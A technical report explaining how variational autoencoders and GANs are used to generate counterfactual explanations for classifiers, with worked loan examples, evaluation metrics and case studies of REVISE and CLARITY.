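# Variational autoencoders and GANs as generators of counterfactual explanations

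## Counterfactual explanations and the two kinds of generator

A counterfactual explanation accounts for a single decision of a machine-learning model by describing an altered input for which the model would have decided differently. If a bank's model refuses a loan, the explanation might be that the model would have granted the loan had the applicant earned 5,000 euros more a year. The altered input is called the counterfactual. The model is called the classifier, and it stays unchanged. The input can also be an image. For a chest X-ray that the classifier labels as diseased, the counterfactual is a second X-ray, as similar to the first as possible, that the classifier labels as healthy.

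Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) brought counterfactual explanations from philosophy into machine learning in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Writing with European data protection law in mind, they noted that a person might want an explanation in order to understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change for a better result next time. A counterfactual can serve all three purposes without describing how the model works inside, which is an advantage when even the toy network in their experiments has 941 weights.

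The smallest change that alters a decision often produces an input that looks like nothing in the real world. Many methods therefore build the counterfactual with a generative model, a neural network trained to produce new examples that resemble its training data. This report covers two kinds, the variational autoencoder (VAE) and the generative adversarial network (GAN). In *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues (2024) add a third kind, diffusion models, which they regard as the state of the art. Diffusion models produce an image by removing noise step by step.

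### The nearest input that changes the decision

Let $f$ be the classifier's score, $x$ the original input and $y'$ the score the person would like to have. Wachter and colleagues look for the input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x').$$

The first term is the classifier loss, which measures how far the altered input's score is from the target. The second is the distance between the altered input and the original. A larger weight $\lambda$ allows more distance in exchange for a better score. One solves for $x'$ by gradient descent, with the classifier's weights fixed, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target. Descent can get stuck in a poor local minimum, so the search starts from several random points and keeps the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

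For the distance they suggest adding up the changes in all features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of its values from their own median:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}.$$

Changing a feature that varies widely across the data therefore adds little to the distance. Minimizing a sum of absolute values also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps explanations short.

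In an invented example, a bank's classifier computes a score of 0.01 × age + 0.04 × years in work and grants a loan at 0.70. An applicant aged 22 with 4 years in work scores 0.38. The median absolute deviation is 10 years for age and 5 for years in work. One unit of distance therefore adds 0.10 to the score through age and 0.20 through years in work, so the search changes only the years in work. At $\lambda=1$ it changes nothing, because any change would add more distance than it would remove from the penalty for missing the target. At $\lambda=100$ it adds 7.4 years and reaches a score of 0.675. At $\lambda=1000$ it adds 7.9 years and reaches 0.698, and as $\lambda$ grows further it approaches 8 added years and the required 0.70.

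The explanation is that the bank would lend to a 22-year-old with twelve years of work experience, who would have started work at ten. If everyone in the bank's records started work at 18 or later, no applicant resembles this person. The nearest point that fits the pattern in the records is further away.

| | Age | Years in work | Score | Distance from the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 22 | 4 | 0.38 | 0 |
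| Nearest point that gets the loan | 22 | 12 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Nearest such point with a first job at 18 or later | 28.4 | 10.4 | 0.70 | 1.92 |

Nothing in the objective favours the last row over the second. It rewards a short distance, and the impossible applicant is closer.

Wachter and colleagues found cruder versions of the problem in their own data. They trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search returned fractional and negative values for race, which the dataset codes as 0 or 1. When they restricted race to those two values, it returned a grade-point average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. Scaling each feature by its spread brought the grades back into a sensible range.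 In a second experiment, on diabetes risk, they also kept every variable within the range seen in the training data.

These repairs work on one feature at a time, so they cannot help the loan applicant. The bank's records include people aged 22 and people who have worked for twelve years, but nobody who fits both descriptions. Wachter and colleagues concede that their method treats the variables as independent. They defend this for checking a file for mistakes, where a person can reasonably assume that an error in one field is unrelated to the other fields. The defence is much weaker for recourse, a set of changes by which a person can turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one, because anyone who acts on the advice must have all the recommended values at once.

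### What a counterfactual has to satisfy

Researchers judge counterfactuals by several criteria, and the loan example involves the main four. *Validity* means that the classifier gives the counterfactual the target decision. *Proximity* means that the counterfactual stays close to the original input. Validity and proximity are the two terms of the objective above. *Realism*, which many papers call "plausibility", means that the counterfactual could have come from the real data distribution. *Actionability* means that the person concerned could make the change.

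A counterfactual can look realistic among all the data and still be unusual for the class it has joined. In *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, Van Looveren and Klaise (2019) give the example of a house that a model values below £500,000. Adding bedrooms and changing nothing else raises the model's valuation above that figure. The new house is still fairly close to the data as a whole because only one feature has changed, but it is an outlier among houses worth more than £500,000 because it has the floor area of a cheaper home. Van Looveren and Klaise therefore require a counterfactual to resemble the training examples of the class it now belongs to.

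Actionability is a separate property, and an informative counterfactual can lack it. For two of the law students, the counterfactual that Wachter and colleagues printed included the condition "and you were 'white'". This reveals that the network's prediction depends on race, but no student can act on it. Race is an immutable feature, so recourse may not change it. Age is an intermediate case because it can only increase, and only slowly.

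The demands can also conflict so that no counterfactual meets them all. If the loan applicant's age stays at 22 and the length of working life must be realistic, which means at most 4 years, the score cannot exceed 0.38. No counterfactual in these two features is therefore both valid and realistic while leaving age unchanged. A method that still returns one fails to meet one of these three demands, and a reader of the explanation should want to know which.

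### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

The same search was used earlier to make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a classifier errs. The change usually means nothing to a person, as when faint noise is spread over a photograph. One well-known attack, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change to an image that gives it another class. Wachter and colleagues call this "a counterfactual by a different name". They add that such altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, and conclude that, for a counterfactual, coming from a possible world matters at least as much as coming from a close one.

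Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, agrees that the same optimisation problem can produce both counterfactuals and adversarial examples (for some pairs of methods, the outputs have been proved to coincide) but denies that the two are the same thing. Freiesleben imagines a classifier that is never wrong. This classifier still has counterfactuals, since for an image of a 3 there is a nearest image that it classifies as a 9, and that image really shows a 9. But it has no adversarial examples. The defining difference is therefore that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly and usually should be.

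Freiesleben draws a second, lesser distinction from proximity. A counterfactual can mislead if it is not the closest one, whereas an attack works just as well when a closer one exists. For example, if a woman is refused and the explanation shows a successful applicant who differs from the closest counterfactual only in also being a man, gender looks like a cause of the refusal even if the classifier ignores it. By this strict standard, many outputs of generative methods are not counterfactuals, because those methods deliberately sacrifice some closeness for realism. The looser usage is the practical one here. It counts any altered input with a different decision as a counterfactual if it serves as an explanation, but these explanations can mislead in the way Freiesleben describes.

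The error test may not apply to unrealistic inputs, because a classifier can only be wrong if there is a correct answer, and these inputs may have none. For example, there is no correct answer to whether a bank should lend to a 22-year-old who has worked for twelve years. The classifier was not trained on such cases, so its output is an extrapolation and tells the applicant little. Restricting the search to inputs that could exist therefore makes the explanations more informative, but it requires a model of which combinations of features occur together.

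### How a variational autoencoder learns

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the VAE. It assumes that each data point $x$ arises in two steps: first nature draws a short code $z$ from a simple distribution $p(z)$, the prior, usually a standard normal distribution in each dimension; then it draws $x$ from a distribution $p(x\mid z)$ that depends on the code. The space of codes is the latent space. One would like to choose the networks' weights so that the real data become as probable as possible. But the probability of a data point is an integral over all the codes that might have produced it,

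$$p(x)=\int p(x\mid z)\,p(z)\,dz,$$

and with a neural network inside, nobody can compute this integral exactly.

The VAE gets round it with a second network that proposes, for each data point, where in the latent space to look. One training step runs as follows. The encoder takes an input $x$ and puts out two vectors, a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, which together describe a small cloud of plausible codes, $q(z\mid x)$. The procedure then samples one code from the cloud by drawing random noise $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal distribution and setting

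$$z=\mu+\sigma\odot\varepsilon,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The decoder turns $z$ into a distribution over data, for instance a mean value for each numerical feature and a probability for each yes-or-no feature. Finally, the procedure computes the training objective and adjusts both networks by gradient ascent. The odd-looking recipe for sampling is what makes this last step possible. Because the randomness sits in $\varepsilon$, outside the networks, $z$ is a smooth function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and the gradient can pass back through it to the encoder. Kingma and Welling found that one sampled code per data point was enough with batches of about 100 data points.

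The objective is the evidence lower bound:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\bigl[\log p(x\mid z)\bigr]}_{\text{reconstruction}}-\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr)}_{\text{distance from the prior}}\;\le\;\log p(x).$$

The reconstruction term measures how probable the original input is under the distribution the decoder produces from the input's code. For numerical data and a decoder of fixed spread, the term is, up to constants, the negative of the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction. This squared difference is called the reconstruction error.

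The other term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another and is zero only when they are equal. It penalizes the encoder when its distribution of codes for an input differs from the prior. For a normal distribution of codes and a standard normal prior, the penalty is $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\log\sigma^2)$ in each dimension. A distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has no penalty, but it carries no information about the input. A distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 has a penalty of about 2.3, so this more distinctive code reduces the total loss only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than that.

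Why is this a lower bound? *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019), by the same two authors, shows that the gap has an exact form:

$$\log p(x)=\mathcal{L}(x)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\bigr).$$

The last term measures how far the encoder's proposed distribution is from the true distribution of codes that could have produced $x$, and it is never negative. Raising the bound therefore makes the data more probable under the model and brings the encoder's distribution closer to the true one.

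The pull towards the prior also helps with generating counterfactuals. It draws the codes of different examples together around the origin so that they overlap, and a small step from one applicant's code then has a fair chance of decoding to another believable applicant. Without this pull, training could scatter the codes far apart, leaving gaps between them that decode to nothing believable.

### How a generative adversarial network learns

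A GAN reaches the same goal without computing or bounding any probability of the data. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, train a generator $G$, which turns random noise $z$ into an example, against a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that an example came from the real data. The two play a game over one quantity:

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\bigl[\log D(x)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z)}\bigl[\log\bigl(1-D(G(z))\bigr)\bigr].$$

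The first term is high when the discriminator gives real examples a probability near 1, and the second is high when it gives generated examples a probability near 0. The discriminator is trained to raise the sum of the two terms, and the generator is trained to lower it. Since the generator appears only in the second term, it can lower the sum only by producing examples that the discriminator classifies as real.

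Each round of training draws a batch of real examples and a batch of noise to improve the discriminator, then draws fresh noise to improve the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues used one discriminator step per generator step, and *Generative Models* (2026) still describes one gradient step for each network in turn. In practice, Goodfellow and colleagues also trained the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead of minimising $\log(1-D(G(z)))$. Early in training, the generator's output is so poor that the discriminator rejects it with near certainty, and $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ then gives hardly any gradient. Maximising $\log D(G(z))$ has the same end point but gives a much stronger gradient at the start.

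For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_G(x)},$$

so that where real examples are three times as dense as generated ones, it puts out 0.75. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the game reaches its optimum only when the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator is left at one half everywhere. The proof of convergence assumes unlimited networks and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Real training has neither. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) points out that gradient descent may fail to settle, and proves convergence to a local equilibrium when the two networks have separate learning rates. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves warn of a generator that sends too many different codes to the same output, a fault that later writers call mode collapse.

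A plain GAN has no encoder because its training never pairs a real example $x$ with a code $z$. Real examples enter the objective only through the discriminator, which returns a single number, and the generator starts from noise that isn't tied to any particular example. No network therefore learns to map data to codes. This doesn't matter for generating new faces, but it is a serious gap when the goal is to alter a particular face or an applicant's data.

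The usual remedy is GAN inversion, which looks for the code whose output comes closest to the given input:

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\;\ell\bigl(G(z),x\bigr).$$

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GAN Inversion*, distinguish three ways to find an image's latent code: running gradient descent for each image, training a separate encoder to predict the code in one step, and using gradient descent to refine an encoder's first guess. Gradient descent reconstructs images better but takes far longer. Encoders are fast but sometimes lose details as important as the identity of a face. *Comparing the latent space of generative models* (2022) describes a simple way to train the encoder after the generator has been trained. The generator produces images from known codes, which gives unlimited training pairs, and the encoder learns to recover the codes from the images.

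If the inversion is inexact, $G(z^*)$ differs from $x$ even before the code is altered. A viewer who compares the original with the counterfactual then sees the reconstruction error mixed in with the change that affected the classifier's output. A VAE has an encoder, but its reconstructions are not exact either, so the same caution applies.

### Adding a condition

Both models as described produce data of any sort. A conditional generator also receives extra information $c$, which may be a class label, a target score or a set of features that must not change.

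In a VAE, the encoder and the decoder both take $c$ as an additional input. The derivation of the bound goes through unchanged with every probability conditional on $c$:

$$\log p(x\mid c)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x,c)}\bigl[\log p(x\mid z,c)\bigr]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid x,c)\,\|\,p(z\mid c)\bigr).$$

The prior $p(z\mid c)$ may vary with the condition or be the same standard normal for all conditions. Yang (2022), in *Training Latent Variable Models with Auto-encoding Variational Bayes*, works through how to train both the plain VAE and this conditional one. Because the decoder receives $c$ directly, $z$ need not encode it, and the pull towards the prior discourages it from doing so. Ideally, $z$ holds everything about an example except the condition.

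In a GAN, the condition likewise goes to both networks, as Goodfellow and colleagues suggested and Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, carried out:

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\log D(x\mid c)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[\log\bigl(1-D(G(z\mid c)\mid c)\bigr)\bigr].$$

The discriminator must also receive the condition as input. Otherwise it would accept a flawless handwritten 3 even when the request was for a 7. Mirza and Osindero trained a GAN this way on handwritten digits, using the digit's class as the condition, and it generated the digits they requested. They presented it as a proof of concept. On a rough estimate of how probable the model made unseen digits, it scored 132, lower than the unconditional GAN's 225.

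The condition's effect on counterfactuals depends on what information it contains. If it is a class label, one can encode a refused applicant with the label "refused" and decode the same code with the label "approved", which should produce a similar applicant in the approved class. But neither training objective includes the classifier $f$. If the labels come from the dataset, the generator learns what approved applicants look like in the records, and $f$ may still classify a generated applicant as refused. Training on labels assigned by $f$ brings the generator closer to $f$, but does not guarantee that $f$ will classify every counterfactual as approved.

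When the fixed features are in the condition, $x$ contains only the other features, so the generator cannot change the fixed ones. Suppose the bank trained a VAE on years in work, with age as the condition. For an age of 22, the decoder would generate values between 0 and 4 years. The applicant's age would stay fixed, and the output would also show that a 22-year-old could not get the loan by changing years in work.

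### Searching the latent space or generating in one pass

There are two ways to get from a generator to a counterfactual. One trains the generator first and then searches its latent space anew for every input. Kirilenko and colleagues give the general loss, which in the present notation is

$$z_{\text{cf}}=\arg\min_z\;\ell\bigl(f(G(z)),y'\bigr)+\lambda\,c\bigl(x,G(z)\bigr),\qquad x_{\text{cf}}=G(z_{\text{cf}}),$$

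where $G$ is a VAE's decoder or a GAN's generator, $\ell$ is the classifier loss and $c$ is the cost of the change. This is the objective of Wachter and colleagues with one substitution: the search moves a code $z$ and looks at its output, where the original moved the features themselves. (The weight has also passed from the loss to the distance, which alters nothing of substance.) A typical run encodes the input, computes the gradient of the loss through the classifier and the generator, takes a small step in the latent space, and repeats until the decision changes. If the generator has learned that nobody starts work before 18, its outputs include no 22-year-old with twelve years in work, and the search has to settle for something like the older applicant in the table. The protection is only as good as the generator, and as Kirilenko and colleagues note, the search can still drift to codes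 that the prior makes very improbable.

The other way trains a network to put out the counterfactual directly. In the common GAN version, the generator takes noise, the original input and the target label and returns $x_{\text{cf}}=G(z,x,y')$. The search moves into the training, which minimises an average over the whole dataset,

$$\min_G\;\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\Bigl[\ell\bigl(f(G(z,x,y')),y'\bigr)+\lambda\,c\bigl(x,G(z,x,y')\bigr)+\gamma\,r\bigl(G(z,x,y')\bigr)\Bigr],$$

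with $r$ a penalty for unrealistic output, typically the verdict of a discriminator trained alongside. A conditional VAE that swaps the label between encoding and decoding is also a one-pass method, and a simpler one, since its training need not involve the classifier.

One-pass generation is fast, which matters when there are thousands of inputs. However, $\lambda$ is fixed at training time for all inputs, and a network that does well on average can still miss the target decision on a particular input. A latent search can continue until the classifier gives the target decision, or report that it failed. It also keeps the generator independent of the classifier, so the same generator can be used to explain several classifiers trained on the same kind of data, whereas a one-pass network trained with the classifier in its loss must be retrained for each one.

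That independence has a drawback. Suppose the bank's classifier ignored age completely. The plain search of Wachter and colleagues would still change only the years in work, correctly showing what the classifier uses. A search among realistic applicants would also raise the age, because the data contain no young people with long working lives, and the applicant might conclude that age had counted against them. The counterfactual would then be unfaithful to the classifier, because it would reflect what the generator had learned about people, when the applicant had asked how the classifier decides on loans. This conflict between realism and faithfulness would arise even with a perfect generator.

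### How researchers score the results

Many scores of this kind exist, and there is no agreed set. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) collected automatic measures for all types of explanation from 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups. They regard tests on people as the gold standard for judging whether an explanation helps anyone. They also warn that a person who sees a strange explanation cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is faulty, so tests on people and automatic scores measure different things.

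The *validity rate* is the share of inputs for which the method produces a counterfactual that the classifier gives the target decision. If 90 of 100 refused applicants receive a counterfactual that the classifier approves, the rate is 90 per cent, as long as cases where the method returns nothing count as failures. Papers measure proximity by a distance such as the one defined above or, for images, by the difference between pixels or between features extracted by a network.

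Realism is harder to put into a number. For images, the usual choice is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* introduced. One feeds a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and records the values in one of its late layers. One then summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those values and computes

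$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Bigl(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2\bigl(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g\bigr)^{1/2}\Bigr),$$

with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated. With a single feature this is just the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Lower is better. FID describes a whole set of images, so it cannot pick out the one unrealistic counterfactual in a batch, and the classifier under explanation plays no part in it.

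Van Looveren and Klaise devised two scores for single counterfactuals. Both use autoencoders, networks that compress an input and regenerate it, and both rest on the observation that such a network regenerates well only what resembles its training data. Say the original image shows a 5 and the counterfactual is supposed to be a 3. Let $AE_3$ be an autoencoder trained on threes alone, $AE_5$ one trained on fives, and $AE$ one trained on all digits. Then

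$$\mathrm{IM1}=\frac{\|x_{\text{cf}}-AE_3(x_{\text{cf}})\|^2}{\|x_{\text{cf}}-AE_5(x_{\text{cf}})\|^2+\epsilon},\qquad
\mathrm{IM2}=\frac{\|AE_3(x_{\text{cf}})-AE(x_{\text{cf}})\|^2}{\|x_{\text{cf}}\|_1+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. IM1 compares two reconstruction errors. If the network for threes makes an error of 2 and the network for fives an error of 8, IM1 is about 0.25, and the image looks more like a 3 than a 5. Above 1, it still looks more like the class it was meant to leave. IM2 asks whether the network for threes and the network for all digits agree on what the image shows, relative to the image's overall size; a low value means that the counterfactual fits its new class about as well as it fits the data in general. Later work such as *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (2022) took up both scores, though *DA-DGCEx*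 (2021) had already shown counterfactuals with a low IM1 that looked less realistic than rivals with a higher one.

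## REVISE: credit recourse found by gradient search in a VAE

REVISE searches the latent space of a VAE for changes that would turn a refusal of credit into an approval. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues designed it to give people recourse they could realistically follow (*Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, 2019). They argue that raising a client's income is poor advice if similar clients rarely achieve such a rise, even if it is the smallest change that would get the client the loan. A model of the client population might identify a more attainable change, such as a larger monthly payment.

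### The search

Joshi and colleagues start from the problem they would ideally solve. Among all the applicants $x'$ whom the classifier $f$ approves and who are not too rare in the population, they want the one closest to the original applicant $x$:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;c(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=1\;\text{ and }\;p(x')>\gamma.$$

Here $c$ is a distance, and $\gamma$ sets how rare an applicant may be. Nobody knows the true $p(x')$, so REVISE searches only among the outputs of a VAE's decoder $G$. It also replaces the strict requirement of approval with the classifier loss $\ell$. This gives the latent search already described, with approval as the target decision and $\lambda$ as the weight on the distance.

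REVISE first trains the VAE on the classifier's training data without the labels. It then encodes the applicant to get a starting code $z_0$ and follows the gradient from there until the classifier approves the decoded applicant. The recourse is the list of all attributes that differ between the decoded applicant and the original.

An ordinary VAE handles credit records badly because they mix categories with amounts of money. Joshi and colleagues therefore used the HI-VAE, a variant whose decoder gives each column a suitable type of distribution. They treated marital status, age group and education as categories and the other nine columns as positive real numbers, and gave the code five dimensions. Some of those nine columns are counts, such as the number of months with high spending, so the decoder can return fractions of a month.

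Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues had described the same search loop a year earlier in *xGEMs* (2018), except that they put the weight on the classifier loss instead of the distance. They illustrate it with data that lie on a parabola and a classifier that separates two classes with a straight line. A search over the whole plane leaves the parabola and crosses the line at a point where no data could occur. A search over the code, which here is a single number, moves along the curve until it reaches the other class. They intended xGEMs for developers, who might use it to find out whether a hair-colour classifier depends on gender, whereas REVISE is meant for the person the classifier has judged.

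### An impossible client

Joshi and colleagues tested REVISE on credit card clients' records. They trained a linear classifier and a neural network with three hidden layers to predict whether a client would default in the next month, and each was about 80 per cent accurate. For comparison they ran the integer programming method of Ustun, Spangher and Liu, which works only for linear classifiers and minimises a user-defined cost. The table shows their results for one client who the classifiers predicted would default. A dash means no change.

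| | Client | REVISE, neural network | REVISE, linear classifier | Integer programming, linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest bill in six months | 2,240 | 1,549 | 3,461 | – |
| Most recent bill | 2,050 | 2,060 | 1,768 | – |
| Highest payment in six months | 110 | 17 | 100 | – |
| Most recent payment | 80 | 0 | 28 | 6,010 |
| Months with high spending | 6 | 1.9 | 0.05 | – |
| Times overdue | 1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | – |
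| Months overdue | 12 | 0.4 | 1.05 | – |
| Marital status "other" | no | – | – | yes |

The counterfactual for the neural network is impossible because its most recent bill is 2,060, but its highest bill in six months, including the most recent, is 1,549. Joshi and colleagues point out this contradiction. It also appears in the other two examples they print for the network. One has a latest bill of 4,995 and a highest bill of 3,028, and the other has a latest bill of 578 and a highest bill of 523. The first of these also has a latest payment of 6,210 but a highest payment in six months of 639.

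The result is even worse as recourse. The counterfactual lowers the client's payment last month from 80 to 0, so anyone who followed it literally would stop paying. It also cuts the months overdue from 12 to 0.4, although no client can undo a late payment already on record. REVISE has produced a rough description of a different client with a better history, without any steps for becoming that client.

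The integer programming solution changes only two attributes, but one change is a payment 75 times as large as the last one, which Joshi and colleagues call unrealistic. They also object that a short list of changes can affect attributes outside the list. Here, a payment of 6,010 would also raise the highest payment in six months, which the list leaves at 110. The client could still make the payment and let the bank update the other column, but someone would then have to rerun the classifier to check that the result is still an approval.

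In another experiment, Joshi and colleagues replaced the classifier with a causal model that predicts whether a newborn twin will survive its first year. They kept the child's sex and birth month fixed by training the model conditional on them. The search changed a median of 5 or 6 of the 121 other attributes, depending on how they assigned the training data. One counterfactual reduced the number of the mother's earlier births from eight to one, and another added diabetes to her risk factors. They concede that this recourse is impractical and offer it as a demonstration. It shows that holding a list of immutable features fixed achieves little if most of the other features also lie in the past.

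### Why the decoder breaks relations between columns

The impossible bills follow from the way the decoder represents a client. Once it has the code, it models every column separately:

$$p(x\mid z)=\prod_j p(x_j\mid z).$$

Any connection between two columns must therefore pass through the code. This works well for loose connections. If one direction in the latent space stands for heavy card use, moving along it raises both the latest bill and the highest bill. But the highest bill must always be at least as large as the latest one, and for many clients the two amounts are close.

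For the client in the table, the highest bill is 190 above the latest one. If the decoder made independent errors in the two columns, each with a standard deviation of 300, the highest bill would come out below the latest about a third of the time, even though each amount was believable by itself. A decoder that had learned the exact average of both columns for every code would keep them in order, because the highest bill also has the higher average. But the training objective rewards accuracy in each column and has no penalty for putting them in the wrong order.

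Joshi and colleagues' suggested fix is to search over the attributes themselves, impose the known rules as constraints, and use the generative model only to penalize unrealistic results. Someone then has to write down every rule, and avoiding that work was a large part of the VAE's appeal.

### Reconstruction error

The distance term is supposed to keep the counterfactual close to the client, so a larger weight should produce a shorter distance. In the experiments with the linear classifier, it made no difference:

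| Distance weight $\lambda$ | Mean movement of the code | Mean distance from client to counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.0067 | 3,607.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.0068 | 3,607.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.0091 | 3,607.6 |
| 10 | 0.4768 | 3,607.5 |

The neural network gave the same pattern, with a mean distance between 3,672.6 and 3,672.8 at every weight.

Reconstruction error is the likeliest explanation, though Joshi and colleagues do not report it. The distance compares the client's real record with a decoded one, so it includes whatever the VAE gets wrong when it merely encodes and decodes the client. If $c$ obeys the triangle inequality, then

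$$\bigl|\,c(x,G(z_{\text{cf}}))-c(x,G(z_0))\,\bigr|\;\le\;c\bigl(G(z_0),G(z_{\text{cf}})\bigr).$$

The right-hand side is the change the search makes to the decoded record. VAE codes typically spread over a unit or so in each dimension, and at low weights the search moves the code by less than a hundredth of that. Unless the decoder is extremely steep, the decoded record hardly changes, so almost all of the 3,607 was there before the search began. At a weight of 10, the search moves the code about seventy times as far but finds nothing noticeably closer to the client.

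A more troubling possibility is that the recommended changes are the VAE's reconstruction errors. All three clients that Joshi and colleagues show had been overdue for 12 months, and in every REVISE counterfactual, for both classifiers, this figure drops to 1.3 or less. If the VAE already loses most of the overdue months when it reconstructs a client, the classifier may approve the reconstruction before the search begins. To rule this out, one would run the classifier on the reconstruction $G(z_0)$ and report how often the decision has already changed.

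The number of changes fits this reading. REVISE altered a median of 9 attributes, the same as the number of numerical columns, while integer programming altered a median of 2. Two of the printed clients had no months with low spending, but the network's counterfactuals give both of them 0.07 such months, which looks much more like an artifact of decoding than a recommendation.

The count alone proves little, however, because Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) found in *Latent-CF* that plain gradient descent on the features of a loan application also changed every numerical feature. Their own method is nearly the same as REVISE, but it drops the distance term and uses an ordinary autoencoder, whose latent space is not regularised towards a prior. On a realism score where higher is better, the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.0431 on loans and a VAE scored 0.0405. On handwritten digits,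 the VAE scored 0.1332 and the autoencoder 0.1326. The researchers concluded that the regularised latent space of a VAE brings no significant improvement.

Their realism score averages how common each feature's value is on its own, so it would not detect a highest bill that is lower than the latest bill. One of their counterfactuals raises an applicant's credit score from 589 to 656 and the interest rate from 9.2 to 11.3 per cent. Lenders usually charge lower rates to people with better credit scores, but the realism score cannot detect that the two changes fit badly together.

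### Slow progress near the boundary

On images, the search can fail even when the VAE reconstructs well. In *Clarity*, Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022) tried to turn a handwritten 5 into a 1 with REVISE. The result resembled no digit, although the classifier labelled it a 1 with at least 99 per cent confidence. They also tried to turn a 3 into an 8, using a version of REVISE that averages the loss over an ensemble of classifiers. The search was stuck near a local optimum for more than 200 steps and then returned an unrealistic image.

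They trace both failures to the empty space between classes. Real images of fives and ones form separate clusters, and a classifier trained on pixels can put its boundary almost anywhere between them. Training also pushes the classifier to switch classes as abruptly as possible, which leaves its output flat and nearly certain on both sides. The VAE makes the change steeper still, because it gives most of its latent space to images that resemble the training data and squeezes the unrealistic ones between the classes into a thin layer.

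The gradient shows what this does to the search. Let $p$ be the probability of the target class and $s=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds. For the usual cross-entropy loss,

$$\nabla_z\bigl(-\log p\bigr)=-(1-p)\,\nabla_z s.$$

Before the boundary, $1-p$ is close to 1, so the pull towards the target class is nearly at full strength. But its direction depends on $\nabla_z s$, which can be erratic in regions where the classifier had no training data. Theobald and colleagues plotted the target probability along straight lines between the codes of two digits and found several local peaks, any of which can stall the search. Beyond the boundary, the pull fades quickly, falling to a hundredth of its full strength at $p=0.99$. Little then moves the image further towards typical members of its new class, and a search that stops at that probability ends in or near the thin unrealistic layer.

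Their remedy, CLARITY, trains the classifiers on the VAE's codes instead of on the images. With $M$ such classifiers $f_1,\dots,f_M$, the search minimises

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ell\bigl(f_m(z'),y'\bigr)+\lambda\,d(z,z'),$$

where $d$ is the distance between codes, and it decodes the result only once, at the end. In the compact latent space the probability changes gradually from one class to the other, so the gradient keeps its direction for longer. Averaging over the ensemble steadies it further. The same averaging had barely helped REVISE, because all its classifiers change their verdict within the same thin layer.

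CLARITY loses little accuracy. Its digit classifiers were right on 96 per cent of test images, compared with about 99 per cent for classifiers trained on pixels, and Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues report 98 per cent in the 2024 conference version of *Clarity*. The main drawback is that CLARITY cannot explain an existing classifier. A bank or hospital would have to replace its classifier with one trained on codes, and the counterfactuals would explain the replacement. Theobald and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not a tool for debugging outside classifiers.

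Theobald and colleagues support their claim of better images mainly with examples. Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026) later compared both methods with their own in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*. On photographs of faces, CLARITY had a much better FID than REVISE, 105 against 443. On digits, the two methods stayed equally close to the original images. Theobald and colleagues had also claimed that CLARITY was about ten times faster because it skips the decoder at every step, but in the later test on digits REVISE took 0.57 seconds and CLARITY took 41. Even if each step is faster, the search can take longer if it needs more steps, and using an ensemble adds computation.

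### Realism can hide what the classifier has learned

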